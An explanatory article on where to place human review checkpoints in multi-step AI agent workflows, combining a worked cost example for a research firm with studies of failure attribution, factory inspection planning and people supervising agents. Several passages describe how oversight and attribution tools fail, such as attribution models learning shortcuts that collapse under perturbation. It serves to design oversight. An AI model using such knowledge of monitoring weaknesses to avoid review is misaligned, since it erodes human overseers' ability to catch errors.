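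For the research firm, drafting is the last step that produces content, so the rule would put the first check on the draft and the second on the extracted table. But the experiment measures only the damage once a fault has occurred, and it treats all wrong answers as equally bad. The firm also has to consider how often each step goes wrong and how serious each error would be.

### Reading failed runs

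The third method starts with real failures and works backwards to the decisive step, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. For each suspicious step, whoever reads the run has to establish what information the step received, how it used that information and what happened afterwards.

One of their examples resembles the column slip. An agent retrieved film rankings at step 12, a second agent compared two of the rankings at step 16, and the final answer at step 19 was that they had five films in common. The correct answer was six. The retrieved table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent left it out of the top ten and included the film just below it. The retrieval was correct and the final answer accurately reported the comparison, so the decisive step was 16.

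If the firm does this for 30 bad reports and traces 12 of them to extraction, it has a strong reason to look at extraction. It still doesn't know the error rate, because that depends on whether the 12 failures came from 100 reports or 10,000. The 30 bad reports also exclude those in which a later step repaired the extraction error.

People often disagree about which step was decisive. In *LongRCA Bench*, pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to a failure and found differences in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. Agreement can be much higher on more uniform tasks. *TRAJDEBUG*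 (2026) reports a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps, and 0.67 on programming runs averaging 120.

Placing a checkpoint doesn't always require finding the original cause of an error. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives credit for a diagnosis if intervening at the step it identifies works when the run is replayed, even if the error began earlier. This is closer to what a reviewer needs, because an analyst who corrects the table before the calculation has saved that report, whether the AI misread the column or an earlier instruction named the wrong one.

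### How well models find the decisive step

Reading long records takes time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. On Who&When, a collection of failed runs released in 2025, the best method tested at the time named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. Step accuracy has since improved. In June 2026, *FALAT* reported 46.0% on the automatically generated runs and 29.1% on the longer, hand-built ones. By October, Deng and colleagues had reached 52.7% on the whole collection.

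In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) came close to that at low cost by starting from the final result and selecting the earlier steps connected to it. Their method found the exact step in 46.2% of the runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 46.7% with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. They gave the models the correct answer to each task, which the research firm would not have until someone had checked the report.

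The best results vary enormously with the kind of failure:

| Failed runs | How the errors arose | Source of the result | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Who&When (184 runs) | Naturally | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant (218 runs) | Naturally | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| LongRCA Bench (1,140 runs) | Naturally | Zhang and colleagues | 24.1% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | Injected | Deng and colleagues | 80.3% |
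| Who&When Pro (6,257 text runs) | Injected | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |

The last row comes from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simple program to rank steps by the words and characters they contain. The same approach fell to 27.1% when retrained for TraceElephant. Part of the gap is due to run length. Runs in Who&When Pro average 7.5 steps, and random guessing finds the right step about 31% of the time, compared with about 9% on TraceElephant.

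The high scores also seem to depend on patterns peculiar to each system. When Duan and colleagues tested their program on agent frameworks it had not seen in training, it found the exact step in 49.0% of runs, slightly less than the 49.4% it would have scored by always choosing the last step. In a more extreme case, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on the labels for one agent framework scored at least 99.7%, apparently because they had learned to look for the place where the agent's reasoning stopped. When the researchers added more reasoning after that place, the scores fell by 31 to 99 points. A firm should therefore not expect a tool that scores 90% on injected errors to do as well on the firm's own reports.

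In and colleagues argue that low scores mostly reflect the assumption that each failure has one correct answer. Human disagreement is good evidence for this, but the assumption probably doesn't explain all of the low scores. Even when Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the label, their method was right only 37.4% of the time on LongRCA Bench. A stronger model helps somewhat. On a 200-run sample, their method found the exact step in 27.0% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

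These tools are more useful for making a shortlist. On 126 runs from Who&When, Duan and colleagues' program was right 37.5% of the time with its first choice, but its top three choices included the labeled step 77.8% of the time. Three random guesses would have included it 34.6% of the time. An analyst could read the three candidates in each failed report and count how many decisive errors came from extraction, calculation, drafting and sending. The firm only needs to know which of these four steps to check, so it doesn't matter if the tool is off by one or two actions within extraction.

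### Ranking the research firm's four steps

The firm can now combine the answers to the five questions by multiplying them: the chance of an error, the harm to each affected item, the number of items affected, the share of errors that reach a client and the share of the harm that nobody can undo. To avoid counting an error twice, the firm counts it only at the step where it began. For example, a growth rate that is wrong because of the $358 million figure counts as an extraction error, not a calculation error.

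The numbers below are invented. In this example, no person reviews anything yet and the firm can't undo a sent email, so all of the harm remains. An item is a statement in the report for extraction, calculation and drafting, and the whole report for sending.

| Step | Chance of an error | Harm per item | Items affected | Errors that reach a client | Expected loss per report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
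| Extraction | 3% | $500 | 4 | 80% | $48.00 |
| Calculation | 0.5% | $500 | 2 | 80% | $4.00 |
| Drafting | 20% | $100 | 1 | 40% | $8.00 |
| Sending | 0.5% | $15,000 | 1 | 90% | $67.50 |

Sending carries the most risk because the firm could lose a client if a confidential report went to the wrong inbox. Drafting ranks third, even though by far the most mistakes happen there.

Now suppose the firm stops emailing reports and puts them on a website where clients can open them an hour later. During that hour, the firm can withdraw a report without harm. An account manager gets a message with the recipient's name and notices 90% of wrong recipients in time. Hardly anyone notices a wrong revenue figure within the hour, because they would have to open the filing to see the error.

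| Step | Loss if sending is final | Errors noticed within the hour | Loss if the firm can withdraw the report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extraction | $48.00 | 5% | $45.60 |
| Calculation | $4.00 | 5% | $3.80 |
| Drafting | $8.00 | 10% | $7.20 |
| Sending | $67.50 | 90% | $6.75 |

Sending falls from first place to third, and extraction is now more than six times as risky as any other step. Being able to undo an action reduces risk only if somebody notices the error in time, so you can't answer the fourth question without answering the fifth.

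The first table ranks sending as riskier than extraction, but that order is uncertain. Extraction would rank first if its error rate were above about 4.2% instead of 3%. If the firm rechecked the tables from a full month of 200 reports and found errors in 3% of them, the true rate could easily be 2.4 points higher or lower, so the check couldn't settle which step is riskier. Drafting and calculation would still carry much less risk than either unless the other estimates were badly wrong.

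## How to calculate where checkpoints should go

The research firm now has an expected loss for each step, but it doesn't yet know whether any review is worth paying for.

### A rule for one checkpoint

A review at a given point pays for itself when:

(chance an error is present) × (catch rate) × (loss avoided by catching it here) > reviewer time + cost of delay + cost of false rejections

For the handoff check after extraction, the firm estimates that 3% of reports contain a misread figure and that catching one saves $1,600 on average (4 statements × $500 × 80%). If the analyst catches 60% of these errors, the check avoids an average loss of $28.80 per report (0.03 × 0.6 × $1,600).

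At $60 an hour, the analyst's 20 minutes cost $20. Suppose the wait costs another $2, and the analyst wrongly sends back 2 tables in every 100 reports, wasting $30 each time, or $0.60 per report. The check costs $22.60 per report and leaves the firm $6.20 better off.

A final check takes 15 minutes and can find errors from extraction, calculation or drafting, so the firm has to apply the rule to each kind of error and add up the results. Wrong recipients don't count here because an approval prompt deals with them. Suppose that without the filing, the analyst catches 60% of drafting errors, 20% of calculation errors and 10% of misread figures.

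| Per report | Handoff check on the table | Final check on the report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected loss from errors the reviewer could find | $48.00 | $60.00 |
| Loss avoided | $28.80 | $10.40 |
| Reviewer time | $20.00 | $15.00 |
| Delay | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| False rejections | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Net gain | $6.20 | −$7.20 |

The final check loses money even though more errors reach it, because the reader can't see most of the expensive ones. Giving the reader the filing as well would help. If that raised the catch rate to 60% for every kind of error and the review took 35 minutes, the check would prevent $36.00 of loss and cost $37.60. It would nearly break even, before counting the work of recalculating and redrafting when an error is caught this late.

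These results depend on the catch rate, which is the number the firm is least likely to know. If the analyst catches fewer than 47% of misread figures ($22.60 ÷ $48), the handoff check costs more than it saves. Measured human catch rates vary widely, so the firm should test its own analyst with seeded errors before relying on the $6.20 estimate.

The firm also has only 40 hours of review time a month, enough to check 120 of its 200 tables. Ideally, it would check the tables the AI is most likely to have misread.

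### Working backwards along a production line

The rule can mislead when there is more than one checkpoint, because an early review leaves fewer errors for a later one to find. If the handoff check removes 60% of the misread figures, the final check avoids $7.52 of loss instead of $10.40.

Factories face the same problem with inspections. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) considered both where to inspect and how much. They showed that the cheapest plan is always to inspect either every item at a stage or none. If costs rise in proportion to the number of items, inspecting a random half costs half as much and finds half as many defects, so a stage worth inspecting is worth inspecting fully. This assumes that inspectors are unlimited and that items look alike before inspection. A firm that can tell which tables are doubtful does better by checking those.

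*Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (Eppen and Hurst, 1974) extended the method to inspectors who make mistakes. *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (Chevalier and Wein, 1997) then applied it at a Hewlett-Packard factory that put every circuit board through three tests. The in-circuit test measured each component separately, the functional test fed the board simulated working inputs, and the system test covered the assembled product. Later tests could find subtler defects, but those defects took more effort to trace and repair. Inspection made up about half of the manufacturing cost, and managers vaguely suspected that they were testing too much.

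Chevalier and Wein looked for the tests that would minimize the combined cost of testing, repairs and defects that reach customers. Their tests could miss a defect or reject a good component. A false rejection cost as much as a real repair, because engineers had to investigate every possible cause before calling it a false alarm.

They solved the problem with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the line. Each defect that remains after the last test has a known cost, such as a field repair and a disappointed customer. That cost determines whether the last test is worth running for any given number of incoming defects. The result gives the cost of passing a defect on to the last test, which determines whether to run the test before it, and so on back to the first.

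The research firm can do this by hand for its two positions. The final check costs $17.60 and avoids $10.40 if nobody has checked the table, or $7.52 if somebody has, so the firm should skip it either way. Without the final check, the handoff check lowers the total from $60.00 to $53.80.

| Review | Cost of review | Loss that remains | Total per report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $0.00 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
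| Handoff check | $22.60 | $31.20 | $53.80 |
| Final check | $17.60 | $49.60 | $67.20 |
| Both | $40.20 | $23.68 | $63.88 |

At Hewlett-Packard, the best plan depended on the type of board. Of the three types that Chevalier and Wein analyzed, one needed only the functional test, one could skip the functional test, and one could skip the in-circuit test. They calculated that these changes would cut expected inspection costs by 23%, 20% and 6.5%. Managers had been leaning towards more in-circuit testing, but after the analysis the factory dropped that test for a number of boards. Its engineers had observed that about 55% of the components the in-circuit test rejected were good. False rejections add up quickly when most items are good, as in the research firm's table of 1,000 figures, where 19 of the 49 rejected figures were correct.

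The savings are calculated, and the factory never managed to isolate the effect on its actual costs. Chevalier and Wein also couldn't apply their full method, because the number of defects reaching a test depends on the tests before it. The factory had records from only one arrangement, in which every board took every test. Similarly, a firm that has only used a final check in its AI workflow has no data on what its analyst would catch at a handoff.

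*A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (Trippi, 1968) gives a rough idea of how much precision the problem needs. Trippi modeled a line with 48 identical stages and a batch of 1,000 items, where each defective item that left the factory cost $20.

| Inspections | Total cost of quality |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | $19,386 |
| 1 (at the end) | $4,548 |
| 2 | $3,775 |
| 3 | $3,620 |
| 4 | $3,580 |
| 6 | $3,599 |
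| 10 | $3,740 |

A single inspection at the end achieves 94% of the possible saving. Costs are lowest with four inspections and only about 4% higher with ten. The exact positions also hardly matter. Trippi tried four ways of spacing six inspections, and their costs differed by less than 0.1%.

These results favor a final check, but they assume that inspectors never miss a defect and that defects stay visible to the end. Trippi gives the example of a part that is easy to test until the outer casing goes on. Drafting has a similar effect at the research firm, because a fluent paragraph hides the table behind it. The firm's steps also differ greatly from one another, so the position of a check matters much more than it does on Trippi's production line.

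### A model of people checking an agent

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) applies the same backward method to people supervising an AI agent. The researchers first watched eight people use three commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Seven of the eight disliked checking the agent's work only at the end.

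The participants mostly handled errors the same way. They checked whether the final result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues call this the confirm-diagnose-correct-redo cycle, and their model measures the time it takes.

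The model describes a workflow of *N* steps. After each step, the work is correct if every step so far is right, and incorrect otherwise. That gives 2*N* states, plus a start and a finish. At each point, the system can run the next step or ask the user to verify the work. If the work is correct, step *i* keeps it correct with probability *p*ᵢ. Once the work is incorrect, it stays incorrect until the user intervenes. Neither the system nor the user knows whether the work is correct until the user checks it.

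Suppose the user last verified the work after step *i* and now checks it after step *j*. If the work is right, every step up to *j* counts as verified. If it is wrong, the user inspects the steps after *i* one at a time and finds the first error at step *m*. The agent then redoes steps *m* to *j*. Every step before *m* counts as verified, but the redone steps may contain new errors, so the user has to check them again.

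Let *V*(*i*) be the shortest expected time to finish from verified step *i*, and *T*(*i*, *j*) the expected time if the next check comes after step *j*. Then:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c*ⱼ + *P*(*i*, *j*) · *V*(*j*) + Σₘ *F*(*i*, *m*) · [*D*(*i*, *m*) + *k*ₘ + *R*(*m*, *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every possible position of the first error, from *m* = *i* + 1 to *m* = *j*. The other terms are:

- *c*ⱼ, the time to confirm the work after step *j*
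- *P*(*i*, *j*), the probability that all the steps from *i* + 1 to *j* are right, found by multiplying their accuracies
- *F*(*i*, *m*), the probability that the first error is at step *m*, which is *P*(*i*, *m* − 1) × (1 − *p*ₘ)
- *D*(*i*, *m*), the time to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m*
- *k*ₘ, the time to tell the agent how to correct step *m*
- *R*(*m*, *j*), the time to redo steps *m* to *j*

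The algorithm starts at the end, where *V*(*N*) = 0, and works backward. From step *N* − 1, the only possible check is after step *N*. From step *N* − 2, the next check can come after *N* − 1 or after *N*, and the algorithm compares the two using the value already calculated for *V*(*N* − 1). It keeps the shorter time as *V*(*N* − 2), records where that check falls, and continues back to the start. The resulting list gives the best next checkpoint for every verified step. If the agent changes its plan halfway through, the system reruns the calculation on the remaining steps.

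Zhou and colleagues leave *k*ₘ out when they compare schedules. Someone has to correct every error no matter when it is found, so correction time adds the same amount to every schedule.

They also varied the inputs for a 16-step image-editing task. When each step is at most 70% accurate, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step. At 99%, it has only the final check. When they made four middle steps less reliable, the checks clustered around those steps.

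### Two steps, worked by hand

A two-step workflow is small enough to solve with algebra. We assume that every confirmation, inspection and redone step takes one minute and that each step is right with probability *p*, and we ignore correction time.

Start from the end, with step 1 already verified. The user spends a minute checking step 2. With probability 1 − *p* it is wrong, which costs a minute to inspect and a minute to redo, and the user is back in the same position:

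*V*(1) = 1 + (1 − *p*)(2 + *V*(1)), so *V*(1) = (3 − 2*p*)/*p*

Now let *A* be the expected time from the start with a check after each step. The check after step 1 takes a minute. If the step is right, the user moves on to *V*(1). Otherwise, finding and redoing it takes two minutes and the user starts over:

*A* = 1 + *p* · *V*(1) + (1 − *p*)(2 + *A*), so *A* = (6 − 4*p*)/*p*

Let *B* be the time with a final check alone. An error in step 1 takes one minute to find and two to redo, because step 2 has to run again as well. An error in step 2 takes two minutes to find and one to redo, and leaves step 1 verified:

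*B* = 1 + (1 − *p*)(3 + *B*) + *p*(1 − *p*)(3 + *V*(1)), so *B* = (7 − 5*p* − *p*²)/*p*

The early check saves time when *A* is less than *B*, which simplifies to *p*² + *p* < 1. That holds when *p* is below (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62.

| Accuracy per step | Check after each step | Final check alone |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 8.00 minutes | 8.50 minutes |
| 70% | 4.57 minutes | 4.30 minutes |
| 90% | 2.67 minutes | 1.88 minutes |
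| 99% | 2.06 minutes | 1.08 minutes |

An agent that gets barely half its steps right is not one that many firms would use, so with equal times the early check rarely wins. But the times are seldom equal. If a confirmation takes *c* minutes, an inspection *d* and a redone step *r*, the same algebra shows that the early check saves time when:

(1 − *p*)(*r* + *pd*) > *pc*

If step 1 is wrong, the early check saves redoing step 2. If only step 2 is wrong, it saves one inspection. Whenever step 1 is right, it adds a confirmation. At 90% accuracy, with *c* and *d* still at one minute, the early check saves time if redoing a step takes more than 8.1 minutes.

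### Spacing checks in longer workflows

For a long run of similar steps, a simple formula estimates the best interval between checks. Suppose a check takes as much work as *c* steps, each step fails with probability *ε*, and a failed check sends the agent back to the last checkpoint. Checking every *k* steps then adds roughly *c*/*k* per step for the checks and *kε* per step for repeated work. The total is smallest when *k* is about √(*c*/*ε*). If a check takes as much work as four steps and 1% of steps fail, the best interval is about 20 steps. If the check took four times as much work, the best interval would double.

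*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact version of this rule and tests it on GPT-6 Astra with 16-step chains of arithmetic. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. When a check cost as much as one model call, checking every 4 steps gave the lowest total cost. When a check cost four calls, the best interval was 8 steps, and when it cost 16, the best schedule was a single check at the end. The predictions matched the measurements at all three costs. But the checker was a program that never made a mistake, and the researchers set its cost themselves, so the test supports the rule's math more than any particular schedule for human reviewers.

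Checking every step is hard to justify once steps are fairly reliable. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks unaided. With an automatic verifier choosing among three candidate actions at every step, it solved 76.2%, at 2.16 times the cost.

The economics paper *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It models a person who checks only the last step of a chain and has the AI rerun the whole chain whenever the result is wrong. If the check takes *t* minutes, the expected checking time is *t* divided by the product of the steps' success rates. For two steps that each have success rate *p*, with one-minute checks, that is 1/*p*² minutes, compared with 2/*p* minutes for checking each step separately. Checking only the last step is faster whenever *p* is above 0.5, a threshold close to 0.62.

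In one of the paper's examples, the AI succeeds at three consecutive steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, so the whole chain works only about once in four attempts. Even so, running the chain repeatedly and checking only the final result takes 15.6 units of human time, compared with 35.4 when each step is assigned separately to the person or the AI, whichever takes less human time. This result assumes that retries are free and that the final check takes no longer for three steps than for one. Both assumptions are reasonable for code with a good set of tests. The second fails at the research firm, where checking a finished report as thoroughly as an extracted table means opening the filing again.

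### The test with 48 participants

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. The researchers simulated the agents and fixed their execution times and errors in advance. Participants supervised an 8-step shopping task, a 12-step image-editing task and a 16-step game of Overcooked. They did each task once with only a final check and once with intermediate checks at the points calculated from the model. The two versions of each task had different content but an error in the same place. Each person also did one extra trial without an error.

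Intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%. The reduction was 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for Overcooked and 7.46% for image editing. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to think about. In a survey afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred intermediate confirmation and seven preferred the final check. One participant said of checking at the end, "I don't know which step to check."

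Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The 13.54% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because every run in the timed comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers gave the model (87.5%, 91% and 93% per step), about a third of runs would contain no errors, and in those runs an intermediate check only adds time. If the saving in the other runs stayed the same, the average saving over all runs would be at most 24 seconds instead of 36. Participants who had just seen an error in six of seven trials may also have liked checking more than they would with an agent that usually succeeds.

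The only alternative participants tried was a final check. The researchers also compared their schedule with randomly placed checks in simulations of 5,000 runs each, and their schedule did slightly better than random checks at the best frequency. But the simulations share the model's assumptions, so they can't show whether those assumptions are right. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing a sensible number of checks, as on Trippi's production line.

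### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that users never miss an error, but in the researchers' first study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. This matters because careless review looks efficient in a model that measures only time, since someone who approves everything unread never has to diagnose or redo anything.

In the two-step case with *p* = 0.9, suppose the reviewer catches only 60% of wrong results at each check. Assume also that misses at different checks are independent and that a reviewer who notices a problem always finds the faulty step.

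| Reviews | Catch rate | Minutes per run | Runs that end with an undetected error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final check alone | 100% | 1.88 | 0% |
| Check after each step | 100% | 2.67 | 0% |
| Final check alone | 60% | 1.50 | 8.3% |
| Check after each step | 60% | 2.52 | 5.9% |

The reviewer who misses more errors takes less time. The early check still looks wasteful if we count only time, but it now prevents an undetected error in 2.4% of runs and adds about one minute per run. It is worthwhile if an undetected error costs the research firm more than about $42, which is the price of 42 minutes of the reviewer's time. A wrong statement in a report costs the firm $500, well above that threshold. With a catch rate of 20%, the break-even point rises to about 75 minutes, or $75, because the early check takes almost as long and catches far fewer errors.

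The assumption that misses are independent is also optimistic. If an analyst misreads an ambiguous column heading the same way at both checks, the second check doesn't help. Worse, everything before a passed checkpoint counts as correct in the model, so a user who follows it will look for a missed error only in the later steps.

Assuming that errors are never repaired favors early checks, because in practice later steps repair some earlier mistakes. Under that assumption, at *p* = 0.5, the work takes 8 minutes with the early check and 8.5 with the final check alone. If step 2 repairs a quarter of the errors from step 1, the time with the final check alone falls to 6.2 minutes. A repair rate of about 5% is enough to make the final check alone faster. In three Overcooked trials in the first study, users overlooked the original error because they thought the agent would correct itself later,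 but it didn't.

The model's measure of time is also questionable, because it counts waiting for the agent the same as careful checking. In the test with 48 people, the agent's execution made up 78% of the total time, and the participants had nothing else to do. If the research firm's analyst works on another report while the agent reruns a step, the redo time *r* is close to zero. With *r* = 0 and equal times for confirming and inspecting, the early check in the two-step case saves no time at any accuracy.

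Irreversible losses strongly favor the early check. Suppose step 2 acts on the result of step 1 in a way nobody can undo, such as paying an invoice from an extracted amount. At *p* = 0.9, skipping the early check saves a perfect reviewer 0.79 minutes per run, but the agent then acts on a wrong result from step 1 an average of 0.11 times per run. The early check is better if each of those mistakes costs more than 7.1 minutes of the reviewer's time, which is $7.10 for the research firm. Almost any wrong payment would justify it.

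The model also always puts its last check after the last step, which is too late if that step sends an email. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their costs leave out money, safety and distress, and they suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is estimated to be. The one-checkpoint rule supports this for the research firm. The expected loss from sending a report to the wrong client is $67.50 per report, while having an analyst check the address for half a minute costs $0.50. Leaving aside delay and false rejections, the check would pay for itself even if the analyst caught only one in every hundred wrong addresses.

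## Does early review beat a final check?

In the research firm's calculation, a handoff check on the extracted table gains $6.20 per report and a final check loses $7.20. That result depends heavily on the assumption that the analyst catches 60% of misread figures in the table but only 10% in the finished report. Some people recommend early review much more generally. GitLab, which sells software development tools, advises teams to put their main human checkpoint on the plan, before an agent writes any code, and to treat the later code review as a "lighter confirmation".

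The argument for early review has four premises:

1. The errors that matter often enter early.
2. They are easier to see there.
3. They are cheaper to correct there.
4. The reviewer already knows enough at that point to judge the work.

The first premise has some support. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault typically occurred about 18% of the way through, although the researchers were looking for the earliest fault. The other three premises hold only in some workflows.

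### 346 wrong numbers in a financial pipeline

*The Hallucination Snowball* tests the second premise with four AI agents that work in sequence. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a short report, and a reviewer checks whether the report is consistent. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text.

The experimenters ran this pipeline on 140 questions about real filings. They inserted two or three errors per question into the researcher's output, 346 in all, shifting dollar amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They looked for the errors at every stage in two ways. A judge model, GPT-4o, flagged suspicious claims without seeing the filings. A simple matching program compared the numbers with reference values, including those in the researcher's original text.

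| Text checked | Found by the judge model | Found by the matching program | Found by either |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The biggest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into growth rates and ratios. The reviewing agent's step made little difference.

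In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three arrangements: no checks, a check after the last agent, and a check at each of the three handoffs. The checks were again matching programs. At a handoff, the program marked wrong figures and instructed the next agent to use the corrected ones.

| | No check | End check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
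| Seeded errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of seeded errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The first handoff check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. The researchers conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

### Problems with the comparison

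The end check could flag a wrong figure in the finished report, but no agent was left to correct it, so the check couldn't reduce the number of errors. The 2.3-point difference between the first two columns is just variation between runs. The experiment compares checks that can change the report with one that can't. If an end check found 67% of the wrong figures still in the report and all of those were corrected, about 19% of the seeded errors would remain, which isn't much worse than 16.2%.

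The researchers also inserted every error just after the first stage, so each one reached the first handoff check as a plain number, and none came from the analyst or the writer. At the research firm, drafting errors are the most common, and a check on the extracted table can't catch them.

Detection may also have declined partly because some wrong figures were no longer in the final report. In the second experiment, about 39% of them disappeared without any checks. If a similar share disappeared in the first, that would explain many of the errors the judge missed. Such errors can still do harm, since a writer can drop the $358 million and keep the 15.1% growth rate.

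The claim that errors become almost impossible to recover by the third handoff is even weaker. The researchers calculate that 89.3% of errors escape the check there, but that is a share of all 346 errors, most of which were no longer in the text. The check caught 37 of the roughly 85 that remained, or about 44%.

Catching an error didn't always repair the report either. In 87 of the 266 cases where a handoff check caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one. The researchers blame the resulting gaps for the lower quality score. They may be right, but the first two arrangements should have produced equally good reports, and their scores still differed by 0.28. Some of the 0.51-point drop relative to the end check could therefore be noise.

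The most important limitation for the research firm is that a program did all the checking. It had reference values to match against and added less than a second to each run, whereas the firm's analyst needs 20 minutes with the filing and will miss some errors. The seeded dollar errors were also larger than the firm's column slip, which changed the figure by only 10%. The experiment is good evidence that raw figures are easier to check than a finished report, but it doesn't show how many errors the firm's analyst would catch at either point.

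### How much cheaper is an early correction?

Software engineers have long believed that mistakes cost much more to fix later in a project. At one series of workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that in large projects, fixing a defect after delivery cost more than 100 times as much as fixing it early.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation for the belief that problems take more effort to fix later to a 1981 book and related work by the same author. The book's data came from large systems of the 1970s. The researchers then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that later fixes did not take consistently or substantially more effort. Better programming tools may have made late changes easier. However, all 171 projects used the same development process, so the result may not hold for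 less disciplined teams. Two of the researchers also work for an organization that promotes that process.

AI probably makes late corrections even less work, because an agent can recalculate and redraft a report in minutes. The work of reviewing those corrections is harder to reduce. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) complained that whenever the agent fixes something, "you have to review it again".

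At the research firm, rereading a corrected report takes 15 minutes and costs $15. The analyst would have to do it for 1.8% of reports (3% with a misread figure × a 60% catch rate), which averages only 27 cents per report. Catching 60% of misread figures in the table, instead of 10% in the finished report, avoids another $24 of loss per report. The firm's case for early review therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise, visibility. The third premise would matter more if the later steps took days of computing or had effects that nobody could undo.

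### What a reviewer can know early on

An analyst who has the extracted table and the filing has everything needed to check the figures, but someone reviewing a plan has much less information to judge it by.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people supervising an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. About half could edit the agent's plan, and the rest could only read it. Three of the six plans were flawed. Of those who could only read the plans, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and the group.

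In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result. Editing raised the success rate to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged plans that were already correct. In the alarm task, 75% and 82% of results were right in the two groups that could edit, compared with 95% and 89% in the two that couldn't.

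The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. A newer one would probably write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot. A reviewer could see the problem in the currency plan only if they knew how the agent would carry it out.

A reviewer's bad advice can also spread like any other early error. *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (2025) reports better results with early human guidance, but acknowledges that wrong guidance at that stage could lead to compounding errors.

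In other cases, an early reviewer may have nothing to object to yet. In *ControlScope* (2026), the reviewer was an AI model that had one early chance to change an agent's next action or replace its workflow. The work continued unchanged after 391 of 432 decisions, and only 2 of 216 paired trials ended better with the review than without it.

People may wait longer than models to intervene. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people who monitored a student's reasoning on brain teasers stepped in 74% of the time, on average about three-quarters of the way through. Language models stepped in 94% of the time, about a quarter of the way through. An experiment with an AI reviewer may therefore not predict well what a person would do at an early checkpoint.

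### The engineer in MarkovSim

Early review makes more sense when the reviewer knows something the AI would otherwise have to guess, such as what the client wants. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that simulates how structures behave under loads and heat. The agents write a specification, plan the simulation, and build it step by step. An engineer must approve the specification and the plan, and the agents can ask for help while building.

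The researchers ran six benchmark problems three times each. In these 18 runs, the agents consulted the engineer at 134 checkpoints. The engineer approved the work at 107 of them (79.9%) and corrected it at the other 27. All 27 corrections concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the shape implied by a drawing, rather than the software.

The "proxy engineer" in the experiment was an AI agent, so the result may not show that people should review the intention and leave the details to the AI. The proxy ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that did the work, and a second AI agent checked its decisions. The proxy could also only approve or give a correction about intent, so the finding about the 27 corrections is partly a result of the design.

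The differences between problems are more informative. One problem needed no corrections in any of its three runs, while another needed three or four every time, so no fixed number of checkpoints would suit both.

### How developers divide their attention

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI coding agents at work. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

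- Before giving the agent a task, they write standing instructions and restrict what it can do.
- They draft a plan with the agent, and sometimes write part of the code themselves to show what they want.
- They occasionally watch the agent while it works, though most rarely do.
- They review the result, which was the kind of oversight they discussed most.

Planning and final review support each other in this arrangement. Several developers split large tasks into small pieces that they can test separately, which makes the results easier to review. Small tasks also finish quickly, which helps explain why these developers rarely watch the agent.

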